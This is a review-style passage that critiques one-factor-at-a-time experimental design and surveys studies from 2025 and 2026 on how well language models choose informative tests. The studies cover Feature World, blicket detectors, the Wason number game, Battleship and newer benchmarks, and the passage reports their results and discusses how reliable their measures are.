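Frey and colleagues list several standard objections that their results don't answer. Changing one feature at a time gives less precise estimates, can miss the best combination, and leaves almost no room to randomise the order of the runs. If a machine wears out during the experiment, for example, settings that the engineer changes late can look harmful when they are not.

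None of the experiments had more than six settings, and Frey and colleagues warn against applying their figures to larger systems. When the published data didn't include repeated runs, they counted all unexplained variation as interaction, which they admit may exaggerate how strong the interactions were. This matters because strong interactions account for most of the adaptive method's advantage. Researchers may also be more likely to run a full factorial when they expect interactions, so the 31 outcomes out of 66 with strong or dominant interactions may not be typical of engineering.

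Ji and colleagues, who developed the Bayesian method for finding software faults, cite the 2003 work as an early example of one-factor-at-a-time designs. They object that such testing can't find faults that arise only when parts of a program interact. The objection holds for a tester who starts from a normal run two or more settings away from a malfunction, but not for one who already has a malfunctioning run. Frey and his co-authors also weren't looking for faults. An engineer can follow gradual improvements towards a good combination, but a tester whose program either works or crashes can't tell whether they are getting closer to a fault.

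Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) later proposed running several adaptive experiments from different starting points and combining their conclusions. This takes more runs, but the engineer no longer has to rely on one sequence of noisy comparisons, in which an early mistake can affect every later step.

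## How well do language models choose their tests?

Researchers have tested language models on many of the tasks used with people, including coloured shapes, blicket detectors and number rules. The models change so quickly that a score from 2025 is weak evidence of what the best models could do by late 2026.

### Feature World

Sawyer and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call their game of coloured objects Feature World. They give the model a text prompt that describes the objects and the type of rule to look for, with instructions to find the rule in as few steps as possible. The rule is a single feature in one version, as in Game 1, and a pair of features in the other, as in Game 2. The researchers made both versions harder by adding colours.

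The 2025 revision of the study compares six models with two simple programs. The optimal program picks the most informative object at each step, and the random one picks any object, including those it has already tried. Each model played 200 games per condition, and each program played 1,000. The score is the share of games in which the player found a rewarding object within the largest number of steps that an optimal player could need.

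With single-feature rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the optimal program or came very close, however many colours there were. The two Gemini 1.5 models did slightly worse as colours were added. GPT-4o's performance fell faster but stayed above random play.

With pairs, most models did much worse, and their scores fell substantially each time the number of colours increased. GPT-4o was no better than random with more than seven colours. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly optimal throughout, so not all language models had difficulty with conjunctions in 2025.

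### What the score leaves out

Because a model scores as soon as it finds one rewarding object, the text version measures only the search phase and not isolation.

A good test can score worse than an uninformative one. Suppose "green" and "triangle" are the only possible rules left in Game 1. A green triangle always scores because it fits both rules, so testing it reveals nothing. Testing a green circle would show which rule is correct, but it scores only half the time.

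Random play also does fairly well on this measure. On the table of nine objects, a player who keeps trying entirely new features always gets a reward by the third test, and a random player does so 70% of the time. In Game 2, nine well-chosen objects guarantee a reward, and nine random picks include one 65% of the time. Most of the scale is therefore below random play, and a model that scores 80% may be choosing its tests rather badly.

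The two rule types are also hard to compare because the version with pairs adds a third attribute, texture. This makes the prompts longer and gives the model more features to track, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the conjunction. A rule about colour and shape on the original nine objects would have separated the two effects, because success would have been as rare as in Game 2, at one object in nine, without the added attribute.

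### The same game on video

Sawyer and colleagues also built a small three-dimensional version with nine objects and single-feature rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro watched video of a factory room and told a human player which object to place on a conveyor belt. A green or red light then showed whether the object was correct.

This version does cover isolation, because the researchers counted the tests needed before the results could identify the rule. Gemini needed significantly fewer tests than a random player and almost as few as an optimal one. It was worse at naming the rule afterwards, and was not significantly more accurate with results from its own tests than with results from random ones.

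The researchers attribute Gemini's lower accuracy to visual errors. In 8 of its 15 games, the model misread an object or a light when it listed what had happened. In the other seven, its accuracy was almost the same as with the optimal player's tests and significantly better than with random tests. The explanation is plausible, but seven games is little data. Misreadings did less harm during play because the model made a new list of all the objects before each choice, so a mistake in one list didn't carry over to the next.

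### A preference for OR rules

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The model could take up to 32 steps, putting one object on the machine or taking one off at each step. It then had to say which objects were blickets.

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND machines than with OR machines. A program that picked the step with the highest expected information gain solved both kinds of machine every time, in about the same number of steps, so the AND machines weren't inherently harder.

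A model that tests the objects one at a time will never light an AND machine. If it instead leaves each object on the machine while adding the next, the machine must light up by the eighth step. The model can then remove each object in turn, putting it back if the light goes off. This identifies an AND rule in at most 16 steps.

GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same sets of results to separate skill at choosing tests from skill at interpreting results. All the models did better on AND machines with the program's results than with those GPT-4o had collected, so poor tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 became nearly perfect. It drew conclusions well, although its own tests were sometimes less informative than random ones. GPT-4o chose the best tests of any model but still favoured OR rules when it had all the evidence it needed.

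Most of the models also behaved more like adults than like 4-year-olds when the researchers repeated the experiment that shows ambiguous results after training on an AND machine. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the preference from text that adults wrote, but they didn't test this.

Their remedy was to make the model write down its hypotheses. The model proposes many different rules, and the procedure discards duplicates and gives the remaining rules equal weight. The model then looks for steps that will eliminate as many rules as possible. With enough hypotheses, models did as well on AND machines as on OR machines. The equal weights matter because a model that assigns an AND rule a low probability has little reason to test for it.

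Some later models don't need this help on small machines. GPT-5 didn't need it in the test by Samiei and colleagues. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard AND and OR game it was given, with up to five objects.

### Do models try to refute their guesses?

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's number-rule game. Each of the 80 games started with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". The model then had 45 turns, and on each it gave its current guess and tested three new numbers. A game counted as solved if any guess was right.

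The researchers tested eight models in 11 settings, since three of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For each setting, they divided the number of tests that should fail under the model's current guess by the number that should succeed. The ratio was below 1 in every setting, which means that the models mostly made positive tests. In Wason's original experiment, the ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the others.

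The table shows the six settings with reasoning. With one added instruction, "think in opposites", the model had to take a property of its last three numbers and try the reverse. With the other, "dual goal", it had to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't.

| Model, with reasoning | Ratio without added instructions | Solved without added instructions | Solved, opposites | Solved, dual goal |
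|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

On average, the instructions raised the success rate of these six from 42% to 56%. They helped the five settings without reasoning much less. Those settings solved 19% of games without the instructions, 25% with the opposites instruction and 13% with the dual-goal instruction.

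Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias hurts models' performance. Models with a higher ratio tended to solve more games, but the ratio can't fully explain their success. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-14B's ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19, yet the share of games it solved rose from 23% to 34%.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of test quality, because positive tests are useful when the guess is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say their hidden rules are generally broad, though some are narrow. The numbers run from −99 to 100, so "all prime" fits only about one triple in 500, while "mixed signs" fits about three in four. A model that guesses "all positive" when the rule is "all prime" should make positive tests. Measuring expected information gain would have distinguished good positive tests from bad ones.

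The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had chosen under the "opposites" instruction. The trained models solved more number games without the instruction. They also improved on a blicket task, though by less than if they had been given the instruction there. The smaller model also got better at correcting its own mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong, it could try again up to five times, and it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% before training.

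### When the rule changes partway

In all of these games, the rule stays the same from start to finish. Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a game in which the rule changed without warning. The model had five objects and a detector. At first, the detector needed two of the objects in order to light up. After it had lit up a few times, it needed the other three instead.

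The first version of the agent had no help. The second followed a plan with four phases: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence and verify the answer. The third also had a monitor, a smaller model that prompted the agent to investigate when it detected signs that the rule had changed.

| Result, out of 50 games each | No help | Four phases | Phases and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
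| Answered before the rule changed (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Triggered the change, then answered without lighting the machine again (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Lit the machine again after the change | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Right answers among these | 22 (73%) | 31 (94%) | 41 (95%) |
| Right answers in total | 35 | 34 | 45 |

Alderete and colleagues emphasise the fourth row and conclude that the phases improve reasoning and that the monitor stops the agent from answering too early. In the totals, however, the phases made no difference by themselves. The percentages in the fourth row also come from a different set of games for each agent, because an agent's own play determined which of its games counted. The researchers adopted this measure only after seeing results from earlier runs.

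In all eight of its wrong answers in the fourth row, the unaided agent named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine does light it, but only three matter. The agent could have identified those three in five more tests, each leaving out a different object. Without the phases, the model sometimes stopped before isolating the rule.

The help made no difference when the detector was unreliable. When it responded to the right pair only 70% of the time, all three agents solved between 73% and 77% of their 30 games. The monitor often detected that the results were inconsistent, but the agent had no good way to handle them. Repeating tests would have been a good method, because the right pair fails three times in a row only 2.7% of the time.

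Sawyer and colleagues had found a similar need for help in a second game, Alchemy, where coloured potions change stones in ways the player must discover. Over ten trials with the same hidden effects, none of the four models they tested improved significantly without help. Three did when they had to write a summary after each trial. When the effects then changed without warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fully if they had summaries and some hints about the game, but not without them. These results come from ten runs per condition.

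### Letting a program do the arithmetic

A language model may judge badly which test is most informative, but it can suggest rules and questions that nobody listed in advance. Several groups have combined a language model with a program that calculates expected information gain exactly, but only for the rules and tests it is given.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Battleship where a player may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships. At each turn, the language model suggests up to ten questions and translates each into a short program. The system runs these programs on many sampled boards that fit the evidence so far, counts how often each answer would be yes, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, so no question can have an expected gain above 0.531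 bits.

This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, to 94% of the maximum. It also nearly eliminated questions whose answers were already certain, which had made up 18.5% of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o.

Better questions alone raised the models' targeting scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because the models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above GPT-5's unaided 0.72. GPT-5 gained little from the program's choice of questions or shots. Grand and colleagues think GPT-5 may already be doing something similar internally.

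The program can't choose a good test for a rule that the model never suggests. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (November 2026) shows how much this matters when the task is to work out what a hidden computer program does by trying inputs. Several methods of choosing inputs worked from the same list of suggested programs, and if the right program was on the list, every method found it within a few tests. Choosing by information gain took fewer tests but didn't make the final answer more accurate.

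Other hybrids from autumn 2026 divide the work in the same way. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies this approach to Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. The combined system predicted people's behaviour more accurately than a language model or a Bayesian learner alone. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proposes scientific models for simulated experiments, and a program weighs them against the data and selects the next experiment by expected information gain.

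### Newer tests

The benchmarks of late 2026 are much harder than a table of coloured shapes. *DiG-bench* (August 2026) contains 70 games whose rules the player must discover by experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 of them. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but that doesn't show that a typical person would beat more than 50, because it counts the best of several people on each game.

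*ExplorationBench* (September 2026) uses artificial worlds whose rules contradict what a model would expect from its training. In one of these worlds, the researchers replayed each system's own best series of tests to it instead of letting it choose again. Nine of the ten systems became less accurate. This resembles the finding that people who watched an explorer learned less than the explorer did. It seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' result that models learned more from tests chosen by a program than from tests chosen by a model, but that program's tests were good enough to eliminate every wrong rule. A system's best tests may have suited its guesses at the time and been less useful when it started again with different guesses.

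*Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026) looks most directly at whether models change one thing at a time. Six models had to find out which variables affected which in the same 15 problems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per problem, and the other four ran at most one. The number of controlled experiments was the only one of 40 measures of behaviour that cleanly separated the strong models from the weak ones.

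With so many measures and so few models, two or three measures would rank the same two models highest by chance, so the size of the gap, ten experiments against one, is better evidence than the ranking. The gap still doesn't prove that controlled experiments led to the better results, because stronger models may do many other things well.

A model's size and maker did not predict its performance well. One of the smaller, faster models found the exact answer 93% of the time and beat every larger model in the comparison. On harder problems it scored 91%, while a larger model from the same family scored 36%.
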